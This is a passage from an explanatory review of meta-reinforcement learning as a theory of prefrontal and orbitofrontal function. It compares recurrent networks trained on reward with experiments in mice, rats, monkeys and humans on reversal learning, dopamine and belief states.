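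The learned process also depends on the problems used in training. If the two reward probabilities always add up to 1, the reward on left also counts as evidence against right, and the ideal estimates after the first trial are 2/3 and 1/3 instead of 2/3 and 1/2. Networks trained on linked options like these did better than the network trained on independent options when tested on linked options, and worse when tested on independent ones. In another experiment there were 11 options and only five trials. One option gave a reward of 5, nine gave 1, and the last gave at most 1, but its exact amount showed which option gave 5. The network learned to choose this informative option first, although it gave only 0.55 on average and a random choice among the others would have given 1.4. Nobody programmed this exploration, and *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the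 need to explore follows from an objective that counts the reward over the whole series of attempts.

### Dopamine as the trainer of the prefrontal cortex

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, based a theory of the brain on this algorithm. Neuroscientists had evidence for two systems that learn from reward. In one, dopamine conveys prediction errors and changes the strength of synapses. In the other, the prefrontal cortex appears to track recent choices and rewards, and to update the values of options, in its ongoing activity. It was unclear how the two systems were related. Dopamine signals also reflected more knowledge of a task's structure than the standard theory could easily explain.

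The theory has three premises. First, the prefrontal cortex and the connected parts of the basal ganglia and thalamus form a recurrent network that receives information about observations, actions and rewards, and produces actions and value estimates. Second, dopamine carries a prediction error that slowly adjusts the connections in this network. Third, animals face many related tasks. Wang and colleagues argue that these conditions are enough for meta-RL, so that dopamine trains the prefrontal cortex to become a learning system of its own. On this account, an experienced animal learns a new problem mainly through changes in prefrontal activity, while dopamine's effect on synapses matters over long series of tasks.

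### Six simulations

Wang and colleagues tested the theory on six sets of findings, with the network's weights frozen in every test. The first came from monkeys choosing between two visual targets. A target became more likely to give a reward the longer the monkey went without choosing it. For instance, a target with a baseline probability of 0.1 rewarded the monkey with probability 0.47 after five trials without being chosen. A good strategy is to choose each target roughly in proportion to the reward it yields, and both the monkeys and the network did this. Tsutsui and colleagues had found neurons in the monkeys' dorsolateral prefrontal cortex that encoded the last choice, the last reward, the combination of the two, and the current values of the targets. Units in the network encoded the same variables. The two sets of results can be compared only on which variables were encoded, because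 the monkey data are the proportions of neurons that encode each variable, while the network data are average correlation strengths across units.

The second simulation concerned the speed of learning. Behrens and colleagues had found that people learn faster from each outcome when reward probabilities change often than when they are stable, and that activity in the dorsal cingulate cortex tracks this volatility. The network also revised its choices faster in volatile periods, and 37% of its units tracked whether the current period was volatile. Suppressing the two units most strongly related to volatility slowed learning.

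Wang and colleagues emphasize that the learning rate of the network's activity was orders of magnitude higher than that of its weights, which was 0.00005. However, the two rates measure different things. The rate for the weights scales how much they change, while the rate for the activity, inferred from the network's choices, is the fraction of each prediction error added to an estimate of reward. The time scales are easier to compare, since training took 40,000 episodes of 200 trials, whereas the trained network adapted to changes within an episode.

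The third simulation is the closest to the OFC work because it uses a reversal task. Bromberg-Martin and colleagues showed monkeys a target on the left or the right. Only one side gave juice, and the rewarded side switched from time to time without a signal. Once a monkey had discovered the switch on one side, its dopamine neurons also responded differently to the target on the other side, before the monkey had experienced that target's new value. The belief-based agent in the earlier example similarly revised its estimate for B after outcomes on A.

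The network's prediction errors showed this effect too. They depend on value estimates that the network computes from its activity, which formed separate clusters according to which side was currently rewarded. The activity moved from one cluster to the other after the outcome that revealed a reversal. It therefore encoded a hidden task state, although the network was trained on reward alone. The match with dopamine neurons was imperfect, because the neurons responded less strongly to an inferred change than to an experienced one and the network did not. Wang and colleagues note that recordings from the lateral habenula, a region that influences dopamine neurons, fit the network better.

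In the simpler two-step task, the fourth simulation, the network tended to switch after a rare transition ended in a reward, as a planner would and as the rats of Miller and colleagues did. Both this task and the reversal task alternate between two versions that a network can learn during training. The fifth simulation required the network to deal with something new. In a classic experiment by Harlow, monkeys chose between two unfamiliar objects, only one of which covered food, for six trials before a new pair appeared. With practice they learned to choose correctly from the second trial onward. Wang and colleagues used images instead of objects and tested the network on ones that had not appeared in training. The network also needed only one trial to learn which of two new images was rewarded. But only 14 of 50 networks reached this level, and the published learning curves are averages over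 those 14.

The last simulation offers a new explanation for experiments that manipulate dopamine. Stopper and colleagues gave rats a choice between a lever with a small, certain reward and one with a large, risky reward. Blocking dopamine when a lever delivered a reward made the rats choose that lever less, and triggering dopamine when the risky lever gave no reward made them choose it more. Wang and colleagues built a version of the model whose action-selecting part receives the prediction error as an input instead of the reward. They then raised or lowered that input at the corresponding moments. The network's preferences shifted as the rats' did, although its weights were fixed. Dopamine could therefore influence choices by informing the prefrontal network about recent rewards, as well as by changing synapses, which is how researchers would normally explain the rats' behavior.

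### Does the network plan or infer?

The two-step result seems to show that model-free training can produce a planner. As evidence, Wang and colleagues reported that the network's prediction errors closely matched those of a model-based algorithm (r² = 0.89). The part of the model-free predictions that was independent of the model-based ones explained almost none of the variance. The network was more consistently model-based than people, in whom Daw and colleagues had found a mixture of model-based and model-free patterns.

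This evidence can't settle the question. The "model-based" algorithm in the comparison kept a belief about which second-step state was currently good, but the agent that Akam and colleagues described, which infers the state without planning, would have the same belief.

Ji-An and Mattar (2022), in *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?*, a poster at the Cosyne neuroscience conference, examined the activity of networks trained on a two-stage decision task. The activity fell into groups according to the second-step state and whether the trial was rewarded. Within each group, single trials lay along a curve, and their position on it roughly corresponded to the probability of each action. The group gives the latest state and outcome, which is the information Akam and colleagues' reward-as-cue agent uses. The position on the curve also reflects the network's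 preference between actions, which can differ between two trials with the same state and outcome.

Ji-An and Mattar also fitted several types of model to the networks' action probabilities. Model-based and latent-state models fitted best overall, but only the latent-state models, which infer the hidden task state, matched those probabilities from trial to trial. Longer training brought the networks' activity closer to the latent-state form. The networks evidently learned to infer which second-step state was good and to act accordingly, while also keeping information about the latest outcome that a pure belief state would not contain.

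Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) reached a similar conclusion by a different route in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*. They measured an agent's preference as the logarithm of the odds that it would choose one action over the other, and plotted how much this preference changed after each kind of trial. For an ideal Bayesian learner in this task, the change depends only on the current preference and the latest events, so each kind of trial produces a single curve. The meta-RL network's plot resembled the Bayesian one and differed from those of the model-based algorithms, but it contained sets of parallel curves instead of single ones. Two trials with the same preference and the same events could lead to slightly different changes, because traces of older inputs distorted the network's nearly Bayesian inference.

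Using the same method, Ji-An and colleagues found that the meta-RL network's preferences did not change from trial to trial as the animals' did. In small networks fitted to the choices of individual rats, a reward after a rare transition often moved the preference toward indifference, whereas a Bayesian learner would come to favor the other action. The meta-RL network in the fourth simulation therefore matched rats in how often it repeated a choice after each type of trial, but not in how its preferences changed.

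A network that earned as much reward as possible over the whole set of training problems would have to choose as well as an ideal Bayesian learner, which is a theoretical reason to expect something close to Bayesian inference. Mikulik and colleagues confirmed that trained networks chose almost as well as the ideal learner on two-armed bandits. They also fitted functions that translated a network's activity into the ideal learner's success and failure counts, and back. The translation worked well, but by one of their two measures it often worked about as well for untrained networks. They suspect that the untrained networks acted as reservoirs and preserved enough of the recent inputs for a flexible decoder to succeed. Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025) report in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* that networks trained only on reward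 can choose almost optimally and still fail to form a compact belief state.

In longer tasks, researchers usually cannot calculate an ideal belief for comparison. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied networks that made repeated attempts at the same maze or video game and kept their activity between attempts. Once a network had adapted to its task, its activity settled into a closed loop and returned to it after small disturbances. Similar behaviors went with similarly shaped loops, so the loop carries information about what the network has learned to do. As Li and colleagues explain, the repetition comes partly from the task, because every attempt starts over and supplies a similar series of inputs. The loops alone are therefore not evidence of a belief about the maze.

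### Where the orbitofrontal cortex fits in

Wang and colleagues aimed to reproduce qualitative effects and did not adjust the model to fit the data more closely, which makes it more impressive that one design reproduced so many findings. But they did not test whether the network's activity could predict the activity of recorded neurons. Most of the comparisons concerned choices or prediction errors. The two that concerned prefrontal activity involved the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex of monkeys and the dorsal cingulate cortex of humans. None of the comparisons used recordings from the OFC.

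In most of the simulations, a single group of 48 units represents the whole prefrontal cortex and the connected parts of the basal ganglia and thalamus, rather than the OFC in particular. Wang and colleagues mention the OFC as a region that encodes reward and may encode hidden task states, both of which meta-RL requires, but they leave the question of how the regions divide these functions to later work. The model predicts that if dopamine neurons get information about a task's structure from the prefrontal network, damage to that network should remove this information from their signals. The dopamine recordings that Wilson and colleagues analyzed partly fit this prediction, because rats with OFC lesions seemed to lose the distinction between the two wells.

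The simulations also only partly test the premise about learning. A dopamine signal could broadcast δ_t to the whole network, but the update also needs a separate gradient for every weight, which is biologically implausible in the way Song and colleagues conceded. The simulations show that reward can produce a second learning process when an algorithm calculates the right change for every connection, but not whether dopamine and the rules of real synapses could do the same.

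Later experiments have looked for the predicted changes in animals. *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics* describes animals that foraged at sites where rewards ran out and later returned. As the animals learned this rule, activity in their medial prefrontal cortex began to reflect values inferred from it before any outcome had confirmed them. The theory predicts this kind of change, but the result does not show that dopamine caused it. Two other studies address the OFC. *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits* (Chen, Callaway and colleagues, 2026) compared recordings from macaques with a meta-RL network that encodes beliefs, and *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex* (Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues, 2023) tested the theory in mice.

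## Does mouse orbitofrontal cortex learn in the way a meta-RL network does?

If Wang and colleagues' theory is right, blocking changes in synaptic strength should slow an animal's progress while it is still learning a type of task but should not affect an expert. Silencing prefrontal activity should impair the expert. Hattori and colleagues tested these predictions in the OFC of mice and trained meta-RL networks on the same reversal task.

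### The same reversal task for mice and networks

Head-fixed mice chose between a left and a right spout by licking. In some blocks, the apparatus loaded a drop of water on each trial with probability 0.6 at one spout and 0.1 at the other. In the remaining blocks, the probabilities were 0.525 and 0.175. The better side changed every 60 to 80 trials without a signal.

A loaded drop stayed in place until the mouse licked that spout, so a neglected spout became more and more likely to pay. If a spout has loading probability A and the mouse has not chosen it for n trials, the probability that it holds a drop is

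1 − (1 − A)^(n+1)

After eight consecutive choices of the 0.6 side, the 0.1 side has a 0.61 probability of giving a reward, so it becomes the better choice. With the other pair of probabilities, this happens after only three choices of the better side (0.54 against 0.525). A good player therefore has to estimate both which side is better and how likely a drop is to be waiting on the other side.

Hattori and colleagues trained five networks, each with 50 units for choosing and 50 for estimating value, using the actor-critic algorithm described earlier. The units had no gates, so a network could retain information only through its recurrent connections. It received its last choice and the outcome for a single time step and had to remember them for the remaining three or four steps of the trial. Training ran for 300 sessions of 500 trials each, and the weights changed only between sessions,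 so the networks had to follow reversals within a session through their activity. The mice were under no such constraint, so experiments were needed to test whether they did the same.

To compare strategies, Hattori and colleagues fitted an equation to the choices in each session:

ln(P_left / P_right) = Σ_i β_i (reward on left − reward on right) + Σ_i κ_i (choice of left − choice of right) + bias

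The sums run over the last five trials. Each β_i measures how strongly a reward i trials ago draws the player back to the side that gave it, and each κ_i measures the tendency to repeat the choice made i trials ago, whatever its outcome. Over training, both mice and networks relied increasingly on recent rewards. The pattern of the five reward weights changed less and less from one session to the next, which suggests that both were settling on a fixed way of learning from rewards.

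### Blocking plasticity and silencing activity

Neurons need the enzyme CaMKII to strengthen their synapses in response to experience. Hattori and colleagues used a virus to make OFC neurons produce a protein that inhibits this enzyme under blue light. The inhibitor prevents new strengthening but leaves existing connections intact. In five mice, the light came on for three seconds after every choice throughout 30 training sessions. Five littermates without the inhibitor received the same light as controls.

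The two groups performed alike for the first five days. After that, the treated mice relied less on past rewards, chose the better side less often and took longer to settle on a strategy. Hattori and colleagues describe the effect as a delay, so plasticity in the OFC made this slow learning more efficient but was probably not its only source.

The same treatment had no detectable effect on experts. Another five mice learned the task without the inhibitor activated, then had ten sessions with it activated, alternating with ten sessions without. They adapted to reversals equally well in both kinds of session. Hattori and colleagues acknowledge that some forms of plasticity do not depend on CaMKII, such as brief changes in how much transmitter a synapse releases. These could still contribute to an expert's memory of recent trials.

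One control measurement fits the theory less well. To check that a month of illumination had not harmed the neurons, Hattori and colleagues recorded from the OFC of one treated and one control mouse after 30 sessions. The treatment had not altered how well the neurons encoded value. This suggests the neurons were unharmed, but if plasticity in the OFC builds the value code, blocking it should have weakened the code. A comparison of two mice is weak evidence against the theory, especially since the treatment only delayed learning. Still, the experiment connects plasticity to behavior without showing that blocking plasticity disrupted the value code.

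To test the role of activity, Hattori and colleagues silenced the OFC of six expert mice on about 13% of trials by exciting its inhibitory neurons with light. The silencing began half a second into the pause after one choice and lasted until the signal for the next. It largely abolished the influence of past rewards on that next choice. The mice relied instead on a preference for one side, rather than choosing more randomly. This preference drifted slowly over days and did not depend on which hemisphere the experimenters silenced.

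In the trained networks, silencing 30% of the units just before a choice likewise reduced the influence of history and increased the bias towards one side. Some loss was expected, since the networks could carry the history only in their units. The result in mice is more informative because mice could have held the history in another brain area.

The mice also largely recovered on the following trials, which counts against the idea that OFC activity is the memory. If a meta-RL network lost all its activity, it would have to rebuild its estimates from new outcomes over several trials. But after more than six seconds of silencing, the mice again used rewards they had received before it. Either some OFC activity survived, or another region also stored the memory. Hattori and colleagues suggest that other regions help to maintain values between trials. The OFC may therefore be necessary for using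 the memory without being the only place that stores it.

### A value code that stabilizes with training

Hattori and colleagues also followed OFC neurons in seven mice over weeks of training. They used calcium imaging, which detects a fluorescent protein that brightens when a neuron is active. They fitted a learning model to each mouse's choices to estimate what the mouse expected from the two spouts. In this model, the value Q of the chosen side moves towards the latest outcome, and the value of the other side decays towards zero.

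Hattori and colleagues then fitted linear decoders to groups of 55 neurons for three quantities: the difference between the two values (Q_left − Q_right), their sum, and the value of the side the mouse had just chosen. Values and neural activity both drift slowly over a session, so they can correlate by chance. To reduce this problem, they had the decoders predict the trial-to-trial change in value from the change in activity. The decoders performed above chance for all three quantities throughout the trial. They also did so when the researchers used only left choices, only right choices, only rewarded trials or only unrewarded ones, so they were not merely detecting the last choice or outcome.

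In both mice and networks, the decoders' weights became more similar from session to session over training. Pairs of sessions with similar decoder weights also tended to have similar reward weights in behavior. A noisy decoder has unstable weights, so better decoding alone could make a code appear to stabilize. But the relationship with behavior held when Hattori and colleagues kept only sessions with good decoding. And in mice, the decoder for the left-right difference became more stable even though its accuracy did not improve.

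That lack of improvement is one of the main differences between the mice and the networks. All three quantities became easier to decode from the networks with training, while in mice only the sum and the chosen value did. In the networks, the left-right difference, which should determine the choice, was also easier to decode when behavior depended more on past rewards, but mice showed no such relationship. Hattori and colleagues infer that the strength of this signal in the OFC does not limit a mouse's use of rewards.

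The mice and the networks also learned different strategies. The networks learned to tend to switch sides regardless of the outcome, which makes sense when drops accumulate on the neglected side. The mice did not, although their pretraining had included about two weeks on a task that rewarded only alternation. They mainly learned to prefer the side with the higher loading probability. Mice and networks trained on the same rewards therefore learned from them in different ways, which matters when interpreting the similarity in their value coding.

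### Does the value code contain a state code?

Hattori and colleagues decoded values, which differ from hidden task states. In their learning model, a failure on the left lowers the value of the left but can never raise the value of the right. For an agent with beliefs about which side is better, the same failure would also raise the value of the right. Q_left − Q_right falls in both cases, so a neuron that encoded the probability that left is the better side would correlate with this difference, and decoding could not separate the two. Separating them would require trials on which the belief and the learned values disagree.

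The silencing results are also inconclusive. In Vertechi and colleagues' foraging task, mice without a working OFC stopped inferring which port was active but still added up rewards, which suggests that the OFC has a specific role in inference. In Hattori and colleagues' reversal task, such mice largely stopped using past rewards, which suggests a broader role in using experience. The comparison with meta-RL networks therefore supports the claim that the OFC learns on two time scales, but it provides little evidence about whether the faster learning uses a state code.

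### Learning or choosing?

*Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice*, by Miller, Botvinick and colleagues (2022), seems to contradict the silencing result. Their rats did the simpler version of the two-step task, with two choice ports at the first step and two outcome ports at the second. The rats learned the values of the outcome ports but chose only between the choice ports, so the task separates the values needed for learning from those needed for choosing.

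Miller and colleagues recorded 477 units, some of them clusters of several neurons, in six rats. The value of the outcome port the rat visited affected the firing of 36% of the units. Only 7% tracked the difference in value between the two choice ports, and 13% tracked the value of the port the rat chose.

They then silenced the OFC in nine rats. Silencing it while a rat was at the outcome port made the next choice less like a planner's. Silencing it from the end of the reward until the next choice had no detectable effect. To find out what the rats had lost, Miller and colleagues wrote the learning rule for an outcome port's value as

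V ← α_V V + α_R r + (1 − α_V − α_R) × 0.5

Here r is the latest outcome, 0.5 is the average reward from choosing at random, and the old value V summarizes everything the rat learned from earlier outcomes. If α_V = 0.6 and α_R = 0.4 (invented figures) and the port has just given no reward, an old value of 0.8 falls to 0.48 and an old value of 0.2 falls to 0.12. If α_V is halved, the new values are 0.39 and 0.21. The difference due to earlier outcomes shrinks from 0.36 to 0.18, while the latest outcome still has a weight of 0.4.

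The silenced rats showed this pattern. The outcome that came while the OFC was silenced influenced the next choice as usual, but the two outcomes before it had less influence than usual. Miller and colleagues conclude that the OFC supplies the expected value to a learning process elsewhere in the brain. The result also fits the state account, because a belief update combines the old belief with a new observation, and these rats seemed to have lost part of the old belief.

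The recordings are harder to reconcile with a state code. The hidden state in this task is which outcome port is currently good. If the left choice usually leads to the left outcome port, the left choice port is worth 0.8 V_left + 0.2 V_right and the right choice port is worth 0.2 V_left + 0.8 V_right. The difference is 0.6 (V_left − V_right), which reflects only which outcome port seems better and by how much. It is therefore also an estimate of the hidden state, but few units tracked it. The value of the visited port was a more common signal, and it does not distinguish a left port the rat thinks is good from a right port it thinks is good. A regression on single units can miss a code that is spread over many neurons, and Hattori and colleagues did decode a left-right difference from groups of neurons. But this difference was not the most prominent signal in either study.

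Part of the disagreement between the studies comes from the word "learning". Miller and colleagues use it to mean updating values from trial to trial, which a meta-RL network does through its activity. They tested trained rats and did not block plasticity, so their results don't conflict with the finding that plasticity in the OFC supports learning over weeks. The results of both studies also indicate that OFC activity contributes to trial-to-trial updating.

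The two studies differ on when the OFC contributes. Hattori and colleagues found an effect even when they silenced it only in the two seconds or so before a choice, long after the previous reward. Miller and colleagues found none when they silenced it between the reward and the next choice. The after-effects also differ. Only the next choice suffered, whereas later choices should have suffered too if silencing had corrupted the update of the mice's values, so silencing seems to have impaired the use of those values instead.

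The two studies therefore suggest that the OFC corresponds to different parts of an actor-critic network. Miller and colleagues' results resemble what Song and colleagues expect if the OFC acts like their value network. Without that network, learning still sometimes succeeds but is much less reliable. Hattori and colleagues conclude that the OFC performs at least the functions of the actor, which selects actions, and that other regions may be the critic. The absence of an effect between trials in rats makes it hard to treat the OFC as a complete meta-RL network, because the activity of such a network has to carry the memory from one trial to the next.

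Miller and colleagues offer possible explanations for similar conflicts with earlier work. One is that species may differ, since silencing the OFC also disrupted choices between juices in mice, while similar experiments in rats found no effect on choice. Another is that the OFC helps an animal use what it knows about the task to revise its strategy, and that this revision happens at different times in different tasks. The rats might revise their strategy as soon as they see an outcome, and the mice shortly before they choose. This would reconcile the results, but testing it would require measuring when the revision happens independently of when silencing has an effect.

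### The same shift in the amygdala

Hattori and colleagues blocked plasticity only in the OFC during the reversal task, so their study cannot show that the OFC is special. Lee, Hennig and colleagues (*Emergence of rapid value inference through meta-reinforcement learning*, 2026) found a similar separation between plasticity and activity in the basolateral amygdala, a region below the cortex that helps animals learn what cues predict.

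The mice smelled one of two odors, only one of which predicted water, and licked in advance if they expected it. The rewarded odor never changed in a stable version of the task, but in a dynamic version the odors swapped roles in the middle of every session. When naive mice first learned that an odor was rewarded, their licking adjusted with a time constant of about 80 trials. After 12 days of reversals, the time constant fell to about 2.4 trials. The mice that learned faster also forgot faster. Mice in the stable task still remembered the odors' values after eight days without training, while mice in the dynamic task had forgotten them after one day, and even after a five-minute pause within a session.

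Lee and colleagues then trained networks of 20 units to predict reward and never froze their weights, so the networks could follow reversals through weight changes, which Hattori and colleagues' design had ruled out. They did so at first, but after repeated reversals they switched rather abruptly to much faster updates. When Lee and colleagues set the learning rate to zero, the networks could no longer learn the stable task, but networks already trained on reversals continued to adapt. A long pause made their activity drift and weakened their memory of which odor was good, as it did in mice. Whether the networks learned through weights or through activity depended on how far back the training algorithm traced the causes of an error, with a longer window favoring activity.

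Infusing a CaMKII blocker into the amygdala impaired learning on the first day of the stable task but did not affect expert mice in the dynamic task. Silencing the amygdala during the odor impaired performance in both tasks. These results parallel those from the OFC. However, Lee and colleagues did not block plasticity during the days of reversals that made mice quick to adapt, so they did not test whether amygdala plasticity builds the fast process. Hattori and colleagues did test this for plasticity in the OFC.

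Lee and colleagues' evidence for a state code is more direct. They recorded from the amygdala in a version of the task with two stable odors and a third whose value reversed. Between trials, with no odor present, 5.7% of units in the basolateral amygdala fired differently depending on whether the third odor was rewarded in that block. Their firing changed mainly after the third odor and much less after the stable ones, as expected if they tracked the block rather than how often rewards had come recently. Silencing the amygdala just before the odor impaired discrimination in the dynamic task but not in the stable one.

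Expert mice also inferred values they had not experienced. After a reversal, Lee and colleagues presented only one of the two odors for up to 20 trials, then tested the other. Expert mice had already changed their licking in response to the second odor, while naive mice had not. Other mice learned that both odors were always rewarded or unrewarded together. When one odor lost its value, these mice expected less reward from the other, whereas mice trained on odors that swapped roles expected more. The mice had therefore inferred the value from the relationship they had learned between the odors.

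Lee and colleagues leave open whether the amygdala itself computes this information about the block or receives it from regions such as the OFC and the hippocampus. The review *Complexity and Competition in Appetitive and Aversive Neural Circuits* reports that neurons in both the amygdala and the OFC of monkeys start to change their responses within a few trials of a reversal, so the order in which the regions change does not clearly settle the question.

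### Medial prefrontal cortex and human OFC

The foraging study mentioned earlier, *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics*, concerned the medial prefrontal cortex, which lies along the inner surface of each hemisphere. Sun, Comrie and colleagues (2026) trained four rats in a maze with three patches of two reward ports each. The ports in a patch became less likely to give a reward while a rat stayed there, and this likelihood recovered after the rat left. Whether a patch has recovered is a hidden task state, because a rat has to infer it before collecting any reward there.

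Sun and colleagues used the activity of 70 to 500 neurons per day to decode the value of switching patches. Early in training, this value changed little when a rat returned to a patch it had depleted. Late in training, in three of the four rats, it dropped sharply on the rat's return, before the rat had found out whether the port would give a reward. The effect of outcomes changed too. Early on, a reward moved the decoded value away from the point of switching and a failure moved it closer. In experienced rats, both moved it closer, because even a reward meant that the patch was running out.

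Individual neurons encoded value about as strongly at the end of training as at the beginning, so the change was in how the activity of the whole population evolved. Sun and colleagues did not test whether this change depended on synaptic plasticity. They implanted probes in the OFC but analyzed only the medial prefrontal data, so we don't know from this study whether the OFC changed in the same way, or sooner.

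A human brain-imaging study gives more reason to single out the OFC. Simoens, Braem and colleagues (2025), in *Two time scales of adaptation in human learning rates*, had people fish for crabs at six places around an island. On each visit, the crabs gathered around a new center, and participants moved a cage to catch them. The variance of the center from visit to visit was σ_p², and the variance of the crabs around that center was σ_s². After seeing the first crabs, an ideal learner should move the cage towards them by the fraction

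σ_p² / (σ_p² + σ_s²)

This fraction, the learning rate, was high at two places, intermediate at two and low at two. The sum of the variances was the same everywhere, so participants could not infer the right learning rate from the first error on a visit and could know it only from earlier visits. With experience, they made larger first adjustments at the places where a high rate was best.

Simoens and colleagues scanned 53 people doing the task and examined their brain activity when they learned where they would fish next, before they had any feedback. In the central part of the OFC, activity patterns for places that required the same learning rate were more similar in the second half of the task than in the first. Similarity based on the places' physical locations did not change. Activity in the occipital cortex, which processes vision, mostly reflected location, and the ventral striatum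 showed no comparable change specific to learning rate.

The human OFC thus seems to carry a setting for fast learning that people acquired slowly. A meta-RL network stores this kind of knowledge in its weights. But the places that required the same learning rate also had equally scattered crabs, so the OFC patterns might instead represent the kind of environment a person is about to enter, and another region might use that information to set the learning rate. This interpretation would be closer to the proposal that the OFC represents task states.

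## Does a network trained only to predict reward come to represent beliefs?

Meta-RL networks learn to choose well, but this does not prove that they have a belief state. Hennig and colleagues studied simpler networks that received odors and rewards, took no actions, and learned only to predict reward. The tasks were simple enough that the researchers could calculate the exact belief at every moment and compare it with the networks' activity.

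### Beliefs supplied or activity learned

Hennig and colleagues compared two models that learn from the same reward prediction error, δ_t. The belief model receives the exact belief b_t at every step. It learns only the weights w, which turn the beliefs into a value estimate V̂_t:

V̂_t = w · b_t

Δw = η δ_t b_t

Here η is the learning rate, and each state's weight changes in proportion to the belief in that state. If the agent assigns a probability of 80% to one state and 20% to another, an unexpected reward raises the first state's weight four times as much as the second's. A weighted sum is enough in these tasks because nothing the animal does affects what happens next. The true value is then the average of the hidden states' values, weighted by their probabilities, so each weight should end up equal to the value of its state.

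In the value network, learned activity z_t replaces the belief:

V̂_t = w · z_t

Δw = η δ_t z_t

Δφ = η δ_t ∇_φ V̂_t

φ is the input and recurrent weights that produce z_t, and the gradient ∇_φ V̂_t measures how each weight affects the value estimate. The prediction error therefore changes both the readout and the activity z_t that the readout uses.

### An odor, then a reward or nothing

The two main tasks come from mouse experiments that Starkweather and colleagues published in 2017. An odor preceded a drop of liquid by 1.2 to 2.8 seconds, most often by about two seconds. The liquid always came in Task 1, but in Task 2 it was omitted on 10% of trials without any signal.

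Hennig and colleagues simulated the tasks in steps of 200 milliseconds. They used 14 states for the time after an odor, when a reward may still come, and 11 for the interval between trials. A belief is therefore a list of 25 probabilities, one for each state. In Task 1, the wait for reward always starts with the odor and ends with the reward. In Task 2, there is a 10% chance after each odor that no reward is coming and the interval before the next trial has already begun.

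A long wait without reward after the odor has opposite implications in the two tasks. In Task 1 it means that the reward must come soon, so a late reward is hardly surprising. In Task 2 it makes it more likely that the reward has been omitted. Just before the last possible moment, only about 5% of the rewards that will be delivered are still to come. The probability of a reward this late is 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 and that of an omission is 0.10, so the chance that a reward is still coming is 0.045 / 0.145, or about 0.31 (ignoring the slight further evidence from the absence of a new odor). A reward at that moment is therefore a large surprise. Consistent with this, the response of the mice's dopamine neurons to reward decreased with the delay in Task 1 and increased with it in Task 2.

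For each task, Hennig and colleagues trained 12 networks of 50 gated units, starting from different random weights. The trained networks' prediction errors showed the same opposite trends and were nearly identical to those of the belief model. The networks had therefore learned to estimate value correctly, but two systems can compute the same value from quite different activity. The researchers ran three tests of whether the networks' activity also resembled beliefs.

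### Three tests for beliefs

The first test used the linear decoder described earlier to estimate the 25 probabilities from the 50 activities. Its score on a new session was

R² = 1 − Var(B − ZW) / Var(B)

where B contains the beliefs at all time steps, Z the network's activities and W the fitted weights. A perfect readout scores 1. The trained networks averaged 0.61 in Task 1 and 0.67 in Task 2, while the same networks scored 0.38 and 0.41 before training. The improvement did not follow automatically from the training target, because value is a single number at each moment and the belief has 25 components. Still, the trained networks left a third or more of the variance unexplained, and their random starting weights had already provided about three fifths of what they achieved.

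The second test measured how well a decoder could identify the true state. The decoder assigned a probability to each of the 25 states, and its score was the average logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct one. No decoder can score higher on average than the exact belief, which uses all the information in the observations. Decoders that used the trained networks' activity scored nearly as high as the exact belief, and much higher than decoders that used the networks' activity before training.

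The third test compared how activity and beliefs change over time. Once the minimum interval between trials has passed, the next odor is equally likely to come at every step, so an agent that is sure it is between trials keeps the same belief until a new odor or reward arrives. Such a belief is called a fixed point. In Task 2 it is the only fixed point, since an agent still waiting for a reward must eventually conclude that none is coming. In Task 1 the reward always comes, so the task does not determine what an agent should believe if it doesn't, and the agent's beliefs could have one fixed point or two. All the Task 2 networks had a single fixed point, as did all but two of the Task 1 networks. Those two had one fixed point for the interval between trials and another for the wait for a reward.

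Hennig and colleagues then placed each network at its fixed point, presented an odor and counted the steps until its activity returned. They called this count the odor memory and measured a reward memory in the same way. In Task 2, the belief should return just after step 14, the latest a reward can arrive, and the networks' activity largely returned then too. Every Task 1 network had a longer odor memory than every Task 2 network. After a reward, the belief settles after the minimum interval of ten steps, so odor memory should exceed reward memory. It did in every trained network in both tasks, but not in the untrained ones.

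### Remembering the size of a reward between trials

The odor tasks require a network to remember events only within a trial. To test memory across trials, Hennig and colleagues used a task that Babayan, Uchida and Gershman (2018) designed for mice in *Belief state representation in the dopamine system*. Every trial began with the same odor and ended with a reward. Trials came in blocks of five, and the reward was either small (1 microliter) or large (10 microliters) throughout a block. Only the size of the reward revealed the type of block.

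Babayan and colleagues also included occasional blocks with intermediate rewards. A mouse that expects only small and large blocks should take a reward of 4 as a sign of a small block and expect roughly 1 on the next trial. It should take a reward of 6 as a sign of a large block and expect roughly 10. A second reward of 4 is then about 3 better than expected, while a second reward of 6 is about 4 worse, so the larger reward produces the lower prediction error. Dopamine responses on the second trial both rose and fell in this way as reward size increased. A standard model with a single state predicts that they always rise, and only prediction errors based on beliefs reproduced the pattern.

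The value network reproduced it too, although its recurrent weights were learned in sessions with only small and large rewards. Between trials, its activity settled into one pattern during small-reward blocks and another during large-reward blocks. After a long enough silence, the large-reward pattern drifted back to the small-reward one, so it was not a true fixed point. But the two stayed distinct for at least 65 steps, the longest interval in the training data, so the activity distinguished the blocks for as long as the task required. This is good evidence that training on reward can create a state code that activity can hold across trials. The inference is easy, though, because a single reward of 1 or 10 identifies the block, whereas in the probabilistic reversal task an agent has to combine many uncertain outcomes.

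### What a reward predictor can leave out

Hennig and colleagues next varied the number of units from 2 to 100. Networks with only two units learned to predict value in Task 2 and matched the belief model's prediction errors, but their activity carried much less information about the 25-part belief and the true state. Larger networks became more belief-like even though the task did not require it.

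A small example shows how a network can predict value without representing the whole belief. Suppose a task has three hidden states, and a reward is about to come in the first two but not in the third. The value weights are then (1, 1, 0), so the beliefs (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) both give an expected reward of 0.7. A network that only predicts reward may respond to both situations with the same activity, and then no decoder can tell which belief an ideal observer would hold.

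Merging the two beliefs is harmless only if no later observation would make them predict different rewards. Suppose a light sometimes comes on, ruling out the first state. Bayes' rule would then change the first belief to (0, 0.4, 0.6) and the second to (0, 0.625, 0.375), with expected rewards of 0.4 and 0.625. A network that had merged the beliefs could not predict both correctly, and training on its errors would favor weights that keep the beliefs apart. Training on reward therefore tends to preserve the distinctions that affect reward, now or later, and may discard all others.

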